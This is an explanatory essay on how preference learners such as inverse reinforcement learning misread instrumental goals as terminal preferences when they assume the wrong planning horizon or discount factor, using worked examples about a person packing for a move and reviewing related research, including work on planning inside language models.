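# Instrumental goals in long-term plans and how a short-horizon learner mistakes them for terminal preferences

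## Means, ends and three different horizons

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what they do. Suppose a household assistant of this kind can shop for Ana, who is about to move house. For several days she collects cardboard boxes, and the assistant has no other record of her behaviour. It infers that Ana likes boxes and is still ordering them weeks after the move, when she has already recycled the old ones.

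The record was accurate, and Ana did choose boxes over other uses of an evening several times in a row. But the assistant misunderstood why she wanted them. A terminal goal is something an agent (a person, or a machine that acts) wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps bring about something else it wants. The boxes were an instrumental goal for Ana, and the assistant mistook them for a terminal one.

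Philosophers draw the same line between intrinsic and instrumental desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that one desire can be both. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. Ana may want boxes for the move and also take some pleasure in a sturdy one. The move itself may not be her final goal. The encyclopedia's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a chain of questions in which each thing is good because of some further good, until the only answer left is that something "just is" good. If asked why she wants boxes, Ana will mention the move. If asked why she is moving, she may mention a shorter commute, then evenings with her daughter. It hardly matters to the assistant where the chain stops, as long as it continues past the boxes.

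The right kind of help depends on whether a person values something as a means or as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is consistent with both explanations. In Ana's case, an assistant that had understood the move might have looked up van hire.

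### Ana's week in the language of rewards

Reinforcement learning has a precise vocabulary for this. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Economists use nearly the same mathematics to model choices over time, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two traditions together.

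A state is the part of the situation at a given moment that matters to the decision, such as how many boxes are in Ana's hallway and how many days remain before the move. An action is what she does next, like collecting boxes, going to the cinema or resting. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Under this policy, she is likely to collect boxes before the move, when the hallway is half empty, and very unlikely to collect them once she has settled in.

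Reward is the number that says how good a state or action is in itself, leaving aside what it leads to. Carrying boxes home in the rain has a slightly negative reward. Value is the total reward Ana can expect from a state onwards, including everything the state leads to. A hallway full of boxes three days before the move has low reward, since she keeps tripping over them, and high value, since the new home is now within reach. A discount factor, β, sets how much later rewards count. It lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more:

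V(s) = expected total of r₀ + β·r₁ + β²·r₂ + …

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards today, tomorrow and the day after. If each step is one day and β is 0.9, a reward ten days away counts for about 35 per cent of its full size. If β is 0.5, it counts for about 0.1 per cent, so someone who discounted that steeply would hardly pack at all.

To choose an action, Ana weighs its immediate reward together with the discounted value of the state it brings about. The usual symbol for the sum is Q:

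Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state)

People don't always choose the best action, so most models add noise with the softmax rule, under which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/σ). When σ is close to zero, the person almost always chooses the best action, and when σ is large, the choice is close to random. Ana will nearly always collect the boxes on an evening when they are urgent, but she will sometimes go to the cinema when it is almost as good an option. Economists attribute the noise to passing influences that the person feels but the observer can't see, such as a sore back. Machine learning researchers tend to model the person as preferring to vary their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts, suitably scaled, give the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

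Ana's choices depend only on Q, which combines her dislike of carrying boxes and the value of the new home into one sum. Anyone who wants to know her goals has to separate the two.

### What the learners take in and give out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or each pairing of a state with an action, from observed behaviour. The data are a log of the state a person was in, what the person did, and the state that followed. Kang stresses that the log never contains the rewards themselves. The learner also needs an assumption about how rewards turn into actions, typically softmax with some fixed discount factor. The people observed might be workers choosing between job offers, physicians deciding on treatments or pilots flying helicopters. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used a model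 with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Learning from pairwise choices also produces a reward function, but from different evidence. Each data point consists of two short clips of behaviour and a person's choice between them. In the common version that Marklund and colleagues analyse, the learner assumes that people compare only the rewards collected within each clip and ignore what comes after. Suppose that, a week before her move, Ana sees one clip of a hallway filling up with boxes and another of an evening on the sofa. She may well pick the boxes, and the learner would then assign reward to the boxes themselves.

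### Three horizons

Three lengths of time are in play here, and the word "horizon" can refer to any of them.

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the observed person looks when acting. Ana's reaches at least to moving day. Researchers often express the horizon through a discount factor, which is small for a short horizon and large for a long one. Two people with the same goal can behave differently because their horizons differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from intensive care, where taking a patient off the ventilator aggressively implies a small discount factor because it puts immediate changes in the patient's state first.

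The *observation window* is the stretch of behaviour that the learner gets to see. For Ana's assistant it was a few days of collecting.

The *assumed horizon* is how far ahead the person looks, according to the learner's model. Designers often choose it before they see any data. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats it as an adjustable setting because it controls how complex a policy the learner can fit, which matters when there are few demonstrations. The paper judges the resulting policy by how well it performs compared with the expert's. That measure is reasonable for imitation but weaker for finding out what somebody wants, since a learner can copy Ana's week perfectly and still be wrong about why she spent it that way.

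These lengths vary independently. A learner may have years of records but assume that people never plan beyond tonight, or it may have only four days of records but model Ana's foresight correctly. Both learners can end up buying boxes, for different reasons.

### Where the problem entered AI research

In 2017 the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans described the difficulty in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their interest came from a proposal, associated mainly with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that AI systems might learn human values by watching people. They thought the approach was promising but listed three things a learner could misunderstand about an agent.

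A learner can misread an agent's preferences if it is wrong about which actions the agent has available, what the agent knows, or what the agent's long-term plans are. If the assistant believes that Ana could have hired professional packers, when she could not afford them, it will infer that she enjoys packing. If someone walks to a café for a drink and it has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walks. An agent with long-term plans may do many things that serve a distant goal without reaching it while the learner is observing. All three errors are cases of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the learner's model of the agent and how the agent really chooses.

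Steinhardt and Evans had two worries about long-term plans. One was that a model can get the goal badly wrong and still predict nearly every action. The other was that a learner needs a long record of one person to see a plan unfold, which econometricians call panel data. Internet services mostly hold brief snapshots of many people, which are closer to what econometricians call repeated cross-sections. Suppose 2 per cent of a town's shoppers buy boxes on any given day. Either a small group of box lovers or a town in which every household moves now and then could produce that figure. Even the long records that some companies keep have systematic gaps. They may include a student's online reading of course notes and Wikipedia but omit the exam, the pass mark and the internship that the reading was for.

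### Too little record, or too short-sighted a model

A short observation window leaves the goal ambiguous. In Bayesian IRL, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with those rewards would have taken the observed actions. If Ana is equally likely to spend four evenings collecting boxes whether she is moving or loves boxes, the assistant's observations don't change the odds between the two hypotheses. The learner should report that it cannot tell which is true. A learner whose prior favours simple, direct explanations will instead conclude that she loves boxes, because of that prior rather than her behaviour.

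*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that shows something close to this. The method infers what a person called Alice wanted from the state in which she left a small simulated world. The researchers have to specify how many steps she acted for. When they set this number too low, a robot working from the inferred rewards did worse. They explain that one or two actions could have served many goals, so the method remains quite uncertain about Alice's. Setting the number too high caused a different error. If Alice had 100 steps and picked only two apples, the method would infer that she did not care much for apples. The same number sets both Alice's planning horizon and the length of her unseen past, so the experiment cannot separate the two. The researchers also warned that real people make long, layered plans and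 that a learner which misses part of one might infer bad rewards, though they did not know how serious this problem would be.

A short assumed horizon does its damage differently, because it produces a definite answer. Give the assistant a model in which Ana cares only about today, so that β is zero. In that model Q and reward are the same thing, and everything that drives her choices has to go down as reward. With σ set to 1, the one-day model can take the logarithm of Ana's choice probabilities, π(a | s), as its estimate r̂. Rawat and Rust discuss this very estimate as a warning, since it fits the observed behaviour perfectly and still differs from the true reward r:

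r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state) − V(s)

The right-hand side uses Ana's own β and V. It includes her small dislike of carrying boxes and the value of being better prepared tomorrow, which outweighs that dislike. The estimate therefore treats collecting boxes as a pleasure in its own right and ranks it above the cinema. A longer record makes this worse in a sense, because it sharpens the estimate of π and makes the learner more confident without bringing r̂ any closer to r. A record that runs past moving day and shows Ana ignoring boxes in her new home doesn't help either, because a flexible one-day model fits that behaviour as a liking for boxes that ends when she arrives.

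Introducing Steinhardt and Evans' essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah remarked that the worry about short-term data would vanish if the learner had a person's entire policy. The learner would then know what Ana would do in every possible state, including one in which the sale falls through and she stays put. This would solve the problem of a short observation window, but a learner that assumes the wrong horizon could still infer the wrong reward. A theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this for a broad class of models of how rewards produce behaviour, including the standard ones. Even when the learner has the whole policy, if its assumed discount factor differs from the true one, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to recommend the same best behaviour as the true one, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. The theorem does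 not measure the size of the error, but the analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

A wrong assumption about someone's planning horizon can sometimes be detected. Yao and colleagues studied several experts who share one reward function but plan different distances ahead. For one widely used IRL method, they show that under wrong discount factors, either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be false. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so a bad guess would usually have failed to fit. This check isn't available for one person's behaviour if the reward function can depend on both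 state and action. The logarithm of Ana's choice probabilities, used as the reward function, then fits her behaviour perfectly under every discount factor, including the correct one.

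## How a short horizon makes a means look like an end

One evening's choice is enough to calculate how far a learner without foresight goes wrong about Ana. She can collect boxes or rest. Give resting a reward of 0 and collecting a reward of −1, because the boxes are awkward to carry. Collecting also leaves her better prepared for the move, which raises the discounted value of tomorrow by 4 compared with resting. Her overall preference for collecting is the difference between the two Q-values:

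Q(collect) − Q(rest) = −1 + 4 = 3

With two actions and the noise level σ set to 1, the softmax rule turns this difference into a probability:

P(collect) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95

So Ana collects boxes on about 19 evenings out of 20. The learner observes those evenings and applies the same rule, except that its model has no tomorrow in it:

P(collect) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(collect) − r̂(rest)))

The learner recovers the rewards by taking the logarithm of the odds. Nineteen evenings of collecting against one of rest gives ln 19, or about 2.94, and a longer record would bring the estimate to 3. The learner concludes that an evening of collecting is worth 3 more to Ana than an evening of rest, but it is actually worth 1 less.

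The same holds for any pair of actions. In the one-day learner's estimate, r̂ = log π(a | s), the term V(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels when one takes the difference:

inferred difference in reward = true difference in reward + difference in discounted future value

The error equals the difference in future value, so it grows with the usefulness of the means. If one more evening of collecting raised future value by only 0.5, Ana would collect on 38 per cent of evenings and the learner would infer −0.5, which has the right sign but half the right size. The error can also make something she likes look like something she dislikes. Suppose a night at the cinema is worth 1 more to her than resting but lowers future value by 4, because the shop gives away its last boxes that evening. She would then go about one time in twenty, and the learner would infer that she dislikes films.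 Where two actions lead to the same future, the difference is zero and the learner ranks them correctly.

Economists have met the same problem in their models. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) describes a case where a short-sighted person can't be told apart from a forward-looking one. Each makes a yes-or-no choice in every period, and the model gives each a constant that measures how strongly they lean towards yes. This constant is the immediate payoff for the short-sighted person and the immediate payoff plus the value of what follows for the forward-looking one, but only the total can be estimated from the data. The result requires that tomorrow's state depend on today's choice but not on today's state. Ana's hallway doesn't meet this condition, because boxes left there today are still there tomorrow. One more box is worth less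 to her as the hallway fills, so a learner restricted to a single constant would fit her behaviour badly, unlike the flexible one-day model.

### Looking a few evenings further

Giving the learner some foresight reduces the problem but leaves a remainder. Suppose it counts tonight's reward and those of the next k evenings, then stops. Ana's true Q-value splits at that point:

Q(s, a) = expected [r₀ + β·r₁ + … + βᵏ·rₖ] + βᵏ⁺¹ × expected V(sₖ₊₁)

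The learner's model includes the terms in the bracket but omits the last term, which is the value of the state where its lookahead ends. If that value differs between collecting and resting, the learner has to account for the difference with rewards inside the bracket. Setting k to 0 gives the one-day learner again.

Suppose that each box will be worth 4 to Ana on moving day, ten days from now, with no discounting. The learner's model already includes a reward of −1 for carrying a box, but it covers only the two evenings after tonight. A box collected tonight sits in her hallway on both evenings, so the learner attributes the 4 to them and infers that Ana gets a reward of 2 for each evening the box is there. If the model covered four evenings, the learner would infer a reward of 1 per evening. It no longer infers that Ana enjoys carrying boxes, but it mistakenly infers that she enjoys having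 them in her hallway.

Once moving day comes within reach of the lookahead, the learner could correctly assign the 4 to moving day. But the last few evenings then conflict with what it inferred from the earlier ones. A state at the far edge of tonight's lookahead will be in the middle of tomorrow's, so a learner with one fixed reward per stored box can only fit a compromise value.

How far ahead a learner needs to look depends on the person. If rewards arrive evenly over time and β is 0.9, a learner that counts tonight and the next seven evenings leaves out 43 per cent of the total discounted weight. It would have to count 22 evenings to leave out less than 10 per cent. Ana's main reward arrives on a single date, so the learner needs to look far enough ahead to reach that date. Learners that study people's choices between short clips can similarly miss what happens after each clip ends.

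### An experiment with the wrong horizon

Shah and colleagues tested what a wrong horizon does in practice, using their method for inferring Alice's wishes from the state in which she left a small grid world. Their main environments were these:

- a room with a breakable vase in the way
- the same room with a toy train, which breaks if anyone steps on it
- an orchard with three trees and a basket, in which Alice has left two apples
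- a train that stops after 10 steps without a new battery, with one of two spare batteries already used

The robot usually also had an explicit instruction, such as to go to a purple door, that left out something Alice cared about. In the orchard it had no instruction and had to infer that she wanted apples picked.

Some means looked like ends even before the researchers varied the horizon. In the room with the vase, the method gave carpets a small positive reward because the usual routes to Alice's door crossed them. In the orchard, it gave a small positive reward to carrying apples and a larger one to apples in the basket. In the battery world, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and disliked batteries, since either would explain why a battery was gone. None of this made the robot behave badly in these tests. The reward for carpets all but disappeared when the method accounted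 for every possible starting point for Alice, because many of the added routes avoided carpets.

The researchers then varied how many steps the method assumed Alice had taken, kept the robot's own horizon fixed, and measured how much true reward the robot collected. They treated Alice's starting point as unknown for this test because, with a known start, the method often detected that the start, the final state and the wrong horizon were inconsistent.

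Performance fell when the horizon was too short, but the effect of a horizon that was too long depended on what the robot had to learn. It learned prohibitions well, because a vase that survives 100 steps is better evidence of care than one that survives ten. It learned tasks less well. In the case of the two apples, for example, the method inferred a lack of interest. In the battery world, the only history consistent with 100 steps was one in which Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in. Hardly any reward function would lead someone to do that, so the robot's performance fell.

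The damage was limited because, at worst, the robot did about as well as it would have by following its instruction alone. That protection depends on having a separate instruction, and there was none in the orchard. The experiment is also only an indirect test of the calculation for Ana, since the method uses a single final state and the one-day learner learns from 20 evenings of choices.

### Assuming too much foresight

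The apples and the late battery show that a learner can also credit people with more foresight than they use. If it knows what the future is worth, the earlier equation extends to cover this case:

inferred difference in reward = true difference + future value the person counts − future value the learner thinks they count

For Ana and the one-day learner, this gives −1 + 4 − 0 = 3. Her neighbour Ben is also moving but rarely thinks past the weekend, so the move adds only 1 to his preference for collecting. He is indifferent between collecting and resting and does each on half of his evenings. A learner that assumes he plans as carefully as Ana gets −1 + 1 − 4 = −4 and infers that he strongly dislikes carrying boxes.

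Ben's learner had the correct value for how much he wanted to move but misestimated how he felt about the work. When a learner instead has the correct value for the work and has to infer how much the person wants the result, it misestimates the goal itself. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with another Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for a reward of -1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, reduced slightly for each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to work, and the learner has to estimate R from her choices.

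A planner with a constant discount factor would never behave like this, except by chance. Suppose the reward arrives two days after the work. Working today is worth −1 + β²R, and working tomorrow is worth β times that. If the value of working today is positive, waiting shrinks it, so she should start today; if it is negative, she should never start. Under a model that assumes such planning, each day of waiting is therefore evidence that R is small.

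Many people instead discount hyperbolically, which means a reward loses much of its weight with the first short delay and less with each further one. One common formula divides a reward that is D days away by 1 + D. If R is 4 and we ignore the small penalty for lateness, working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33, while planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.5. Alice therefore prefers tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison and puts the work off again. She delays for eight days this way, even though she wants the result four times as much as she minds the work. On the ninth day her only alternative is never doing the work, which is worth 0, so she works.

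Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners on this behaviour. One assumed that Alice planned optimally, with an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, meaning that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The other learner allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

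The more flexible learner avoided a false conclusion, but that doesn't mean it found the right one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies a related kind of discounting, in which one number discounts rewards for each step of delay and another discounts everything that isn't immediate. It proves that, for any values of the two numbers, some set of rewards will explain the observed choices. An economist therefore needs further assumptions to tell from behaviour whether somebody is a procrastinator or simply dislikes the task.

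*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) uses one such assumption. The analyst finds two situations in which the immediate rewards compare the same way but the future prospects differ. Under suitable conditions, if people behave the same in both, their discount factor must be zero. If they behave differently, the size of the difference narrows down the discount factor, although more than one value may still fit.

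### A slightly wrong discount factor

A learner with no foresight is an extreme case. Designers are more likely to choose a discount factor that is somewhat wrong, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, examines how large the resulting error can be.

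Skalse and Abate use a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank every possible policy in the same order, and at 1 in exactly opposite orders. At about 0.5 the rankings are roughly unrelated, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart. Their theorem covers every model of behaviour that discounts in the standard way. If actions affect what happens next and the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

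They explain the reason with an environment of three states, which fits Ana's case easily. From her old flat she can go straight to the new home, or she can first fill the hallway with boxes and then go. Her discount factor is 0.90, and the learner assumes 0.89. Take any reward function that fits her behaviour under the learner's assumption. Add 89 to the reward for filling the hallway and subtract 100 from the reward for going from there to the new home. The learner discounts the later change by 0.89, so the two cancel:

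89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0

The altered function predicts the same behaviour as before, and the data give the learner no reason to prefer either. For someone with Ana's real patience they don't cancel:

89 − 0.90 × 100 = −1

Packing is now worth 1 less than it was. Changes ten times as large would make it worth 10 less, or 10 more with the signs reversed. Moving enough reward between the two steps can make almost any choice the best one for Ana under the fitted function, without changing the learner's predictions.

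This worst case is rather contrived. The learner has to attribute rewards in the tens or hundreds to a person whose real feelings about boxes are around −1, and a learner that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to do that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for robustness to fail under their definition, even if most pairs are harmless. They suggest that restricting the set of allowed reward functions might restore some guarantees, as long as the smaller set still contains the true one.

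Suppose, in a more ordinary case, that the 4 points of future value come from a single benefit on moving day, ten days away. At a discount factor of 0.9, that benefit must be worth about 11.5 that day. A learner given this figure but using a discount factor of 0.89 calculates 3.6 points of future value for Ana and infers a reward of −0.6 for carrying boxes, which understates her dislike of it. At about 0.87 the inferred reward reaches zero, and below that the learner infers that she enjoys the carrying. At 0.8 the inferred reward is 1.8. The error grows smoothly, but with a goal ten days away, underestimating the discount factor by 0.03 is enough for the learner to miss her dislike entirely.

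A wrong noise level does far less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that misjudging how randomly a person acts amounts to multiplying all their rewards by the same positive number. A learner that assumed σ was 2 for Ana, when it is 1, would infer an immediate reward of −2 and a future value of 8. Every comparison would come out the same way, and the boxes would still be something she puts up with for the sake of the move. The discount factor, however, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, so an error there changes how much of a choice the learner attributes to each.

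### Several people with the same goal

The behaviour of several people who differ only in patience can sometimes reveal both the rewards and the discount factor, even if one person's behaviour cannot, as in the setting that Yao and colleagues studied. For example, three neighbours might want the same things from a move, but one starts packing a month ahead, one a week ahead and one the night before. Any proposed reward function then has to explain all three packing times.

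Adding people helps because each one contributes more equations than unknowns. In this setting, the reward depends only on the state. With 10 states and 3 actions, each additional person adds 30 equations, one for each action in each state, but only 10 unknowns, the values that person attaches to the states. With enough people, wrong discount factors produce equations that contradict each other.

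The researchers tried this in three small simulated tasks. In the first, the experts weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. In the second, they chose between a small nearby reward and a large, more distant one. In the third, they risked falling off a cliff for a large reward. Each task had three experts. The researchers searched over discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true values allowed any reward function to fit.

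With two experts the result was much worse. In the first task, for each pair of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward function fit, up to a constant. About 40 per cent of these functions did badly on new tasks, with errors above 0.5 on the researchers' scale. A learner that assumed one of the pairs behind these bad functions would have found that only the wrong reward function fit, and that it fit perfectly.

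Yao and colleagues also built two algorithms that estimate the rewards and the discount factors together. On one task, the estimated discount factors for the three experts were roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. These differed from the true values but put the experts in the right order, which is enough to tell who was planning further ahead. Most of the learned reward functions carried over well to similar tasks. However, the approach makes the demanding assumption that the experts want the same things and differ only in patience. Real neighbours may differ in both, a case they leave to future work. Their theory also requires an exact match to the experts' behaviour, but their second algorithm accepts an approximate match, which allows more wrong answers than the equations would.

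### Why a shorter horizon can work better

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Yiqing Xu, Finale Doshi-Velez and David Hsu, seems to contradict this. It reports that learners often do better when they assume a shorter horizon than the true one, especially when they have little data.

Xu and colleagues tested two standard IRL methods on four grid-world tasks. Two of the tasks had rewards at goal squares, 4 on a 10-by-10 grid and 6 on a 15-by-15 grid. In the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. For each of 20 smaller discount factors, the learner inferred a reward function and planned with it, using the same discount factor for both. The researchers then counted the squares where the learner's chosen action differed from the expert's. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best discount factor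 was below 0.99. With limited data, errors typically fell to a minimum as the discount factor rose, then climbed steeply.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner fits the accidents of a small sample and then does badly elsewhere. They prove that the loss from using the learned policy, judged by the expert's own rewards, is with high probability at most the sum of two terms:

[2·R_max / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[(1/2N) · log(|S|·|Π| / 2δ)] + R_max · (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

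Here γ̂ is the assumed discount factor and γ₀ the true one, N is the number of observed choices, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. The first term is the error from too little data, and the second is the error from planning with too short a horizon. If γ₀ is 0.99, raising γ̂ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the second term from 90 times R_max to zero, but it also multiplies the fraction at the front of the first term by 100. With few observations, the first term can grow by more than the second shrinks.

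In the paper's argument that |Π| grows with the horizon, the action with the highest immediate reward in each state stays fixed. A learner that can set those rewards can fit any behaviour without foresight, as Ana's one-day learner does. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the effect than the count of policies.

With very few observations, the best discount factor was high, meaning a long horizon, because looking ahead helped the learner guess what the expert would do on squares it had never seen. The best discount factor fell sharply with a moderate amount of data, then gradually rose again as data increased. When data were plentiful, one of the two methods did well even with a very short horizon, because it could copy the expert square by square. The other method couldn't copy the expert this way because it had to build its rewards from a fixed list of features.

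These findings and those of Skalse and Abate can both hold because they judge reward functions differently. Xu and colleagues judge a reward function together with the horizon that produced it, by whether the pair leads to the expert's actions in the environment where the expert acted. An error in the reward can then cancel the error of a short horizon. For example, the one-day learner's reward of +3 for collecting, used without foresight, makes an assistant collect boxes on 95 per cent of evenings before the move, as Ana does. Skalse and Abate judge the reward function alone, by how it ranks every possible policy, so the short horizon cannot cancel its error.

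The difference shows when someone uses the reward function elsewhere. After the move, another box does nothing for Ana's future, so collecting has only its immediate reward of −1, and she would collect on about 27 per cent of evenings, purely because of the noise in her choices. An assistant that still assigns +3 to collecting would collect on 95 per cent of evenings.

The two papers also assume different amounts of evidence. Skalse and Abate give the learner the person's whole policy, so any error comes from the wrong assumption and not from sampling. Xu and colleagues study small samples, where sampling error can be the larger problem.

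Designers who don't know the right horizon can choose one by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted each candidate discount factor to 80 per cent of the observed choices and kept the one that best predicted the other 20 per cent. This method performed almost as well as choosing the horizon with full knowledge of the expert's actions. But it selects the horizon that best predicts actions, which in these experiments was consistently shorter than the expert's own.

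## Why accurate predictions can hide the mistake

Designers often choose the model that best predicts what people do, for example by cross-validation. Steinhardt and Evans argued in 2017 that this can favour a model that attributes the wrong goal to them. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict the task every day and be right 99 per cent of the time.

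The enjoyment model treats the task as something the person enjoys for its own sake, while the goal model includes the goal and the way the task leads to it. The two models may disagree about only one day in a hundred. If the designer weights every day equally, that day makes up 1 per cent of the score. The argument also assumes that the goal model will contain some errors, because it has to describe how three months of work add up to a result, and a mistake in that description can spoil the prediction for any day. If the goal model wrongly predicts a rest on two of the other 99 days, it scores 98 per cent, while the enjoyment model scores 99. A designer who goes by accuracy would then choose the enjoyment model. Steinhardt and Evans add that longer plans may make this more likely.

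### Scoring the two models

Accuracy treats a near miss and a confident error alike, so researchers often use the log-score instead. The model assigns a probability to each possible action, and its loss for the day is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took, measured in nats. A model that gave that action a probability of 0.99 loses about 0.01 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6.

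Suppose the enjoyment model gives the task a probability of 0.99 every day. Over the whole record it loses:

−(99 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.01) ≈ 0.99 + 4.61 = 5.60 nats

More than four-fifths of this loss comes from the last day. No other fixed probability would give a lower loss. For example, 0.999 would give 7.0 nats and 0.9 would give 12.7.

The goal model loses the same amount if the probability it gives to the person's actual behaviour has a geometric average of:

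e^(−5.60/100) ≈ 0.946

Above that average, the goal model ranks first. It loses only 3.0 nats if it assigns a probability of 0.97 every day, but at 0.94 it loses 6.2 and ranks second.

The argument is therefore much weaker under the log-score than under accuracy. The goal model can give lower probabilities than the enjoyment model to what happens on every ordinary day and still score better, because it gives a higher probability to what happens on day 100. But a confident prediction of the wrong date hurts its score more than uncertainty about the date. If it gives each day's prediction a probability of 99 per cent but places the goal on day 95, it is wrong on days 95 and 100 and loses 10.2 nats in total. A goal model that treats all 100 days as equally likely dates, and has no other uncertainty about the task, loses 4.6 nats and scores better than the enjoyment model.

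Longer plans narrow the margin, as Steinhardt and Evans expected. To beat the best fixed probability in each case, the goal model has to assign an average probability of more than 0.72 for a 10-day plan and more than 0.992 for a 1,000-day plan.

The enjoyment model is also easy to beat, because its taste never changes. The flexible one-day learner, which takes the logarithm of the choice probabilities as its reward, can fit a liking for the task that disappears on day 100. It can then match the person's behaviour on every day, so the designer has no reason to reject it based on its log-score.

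### Clues in the details

One might object that real behaviour includes much more than whether someone did a task. A student studying for an exam skips the chapters that aren't on it and does more past papers as the date approaches. Someone who reads for pleasure has no reason to do either. A model that represents the student's goal can predict these details, which improves its score every day.

The goal model's gain can be large. Suppose the student chooses each day between a chapter that is on the exam and an equally interesting one that isn't, and always picks the one on the exam. If the goal model gives that choice a probability of 0.9 and the enjoyment model gives it 0.5, the goal model gains 0.59 nats a day, or 58 nats over 99 days. That is ten times the enjoyment model's entire loss in the original example. But the goal model gains nothing if the log records only that the student studied,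 and not which chapter.

Steinhardt and Evans thought the objection reasonable and answered it with an example from language modelling. The models with the best log-scores treated language essentially as a sequence, although linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. One would expect tree-based models to predict the next word better than n-gram models, which look only at the last few words, but those that researchers had tried, including neural ones, did worse or at least had not caught on. Steinhardt and Evans suggested that tree structure helps only in uncommon cases, such as long or nested dependencies between words, and that modelling plans might likewise make little difference to a preference learner's score.

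This was a fair summary in 2017, but later work has weakened it. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) compared three language models with the same number of parameters and the same training data. The two that learned syntax trees along with the words predicted text better than the one that learned from words alone. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested whether such gains come merely from the extra computation that longer sequences allow. It replaced the real trees with trivial ones that nest every sentence in the same direction, whatever its grammar, and the predictions got worse, so the true structure does seem to help. Still, the leading language models learn mostly from plain sequences of text, so Steinhardt and Evans were right about what people would adopt.

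Sequence models can also contain more structure than their training suggests. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an", while the two smallest always chose "a". The paper also identified features inside the models that represented the planned noun. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a".

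The two smallest models resemble the enjoyment model. Most nouns take "a", so always predicting "a" scores well, and planning improves predictions only in the minority of cases that need "an". The larger models still learned to plan in at least some of those cases. This is some evidence against the 2017 reply, but the Qwen-3 models had also been tuned to follow instructions, so we can't attribute their planning to text prediction alone.

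The evidence is thinner for longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models completing rhyming couplets often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. They contrast this with earlier work in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and built the line to fit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

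Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information a model holds from information it uses. In the larger models tested, they could read a couplet's coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of cases. The replacement had almost no effect on the others, because they relied on the last word of the first line.

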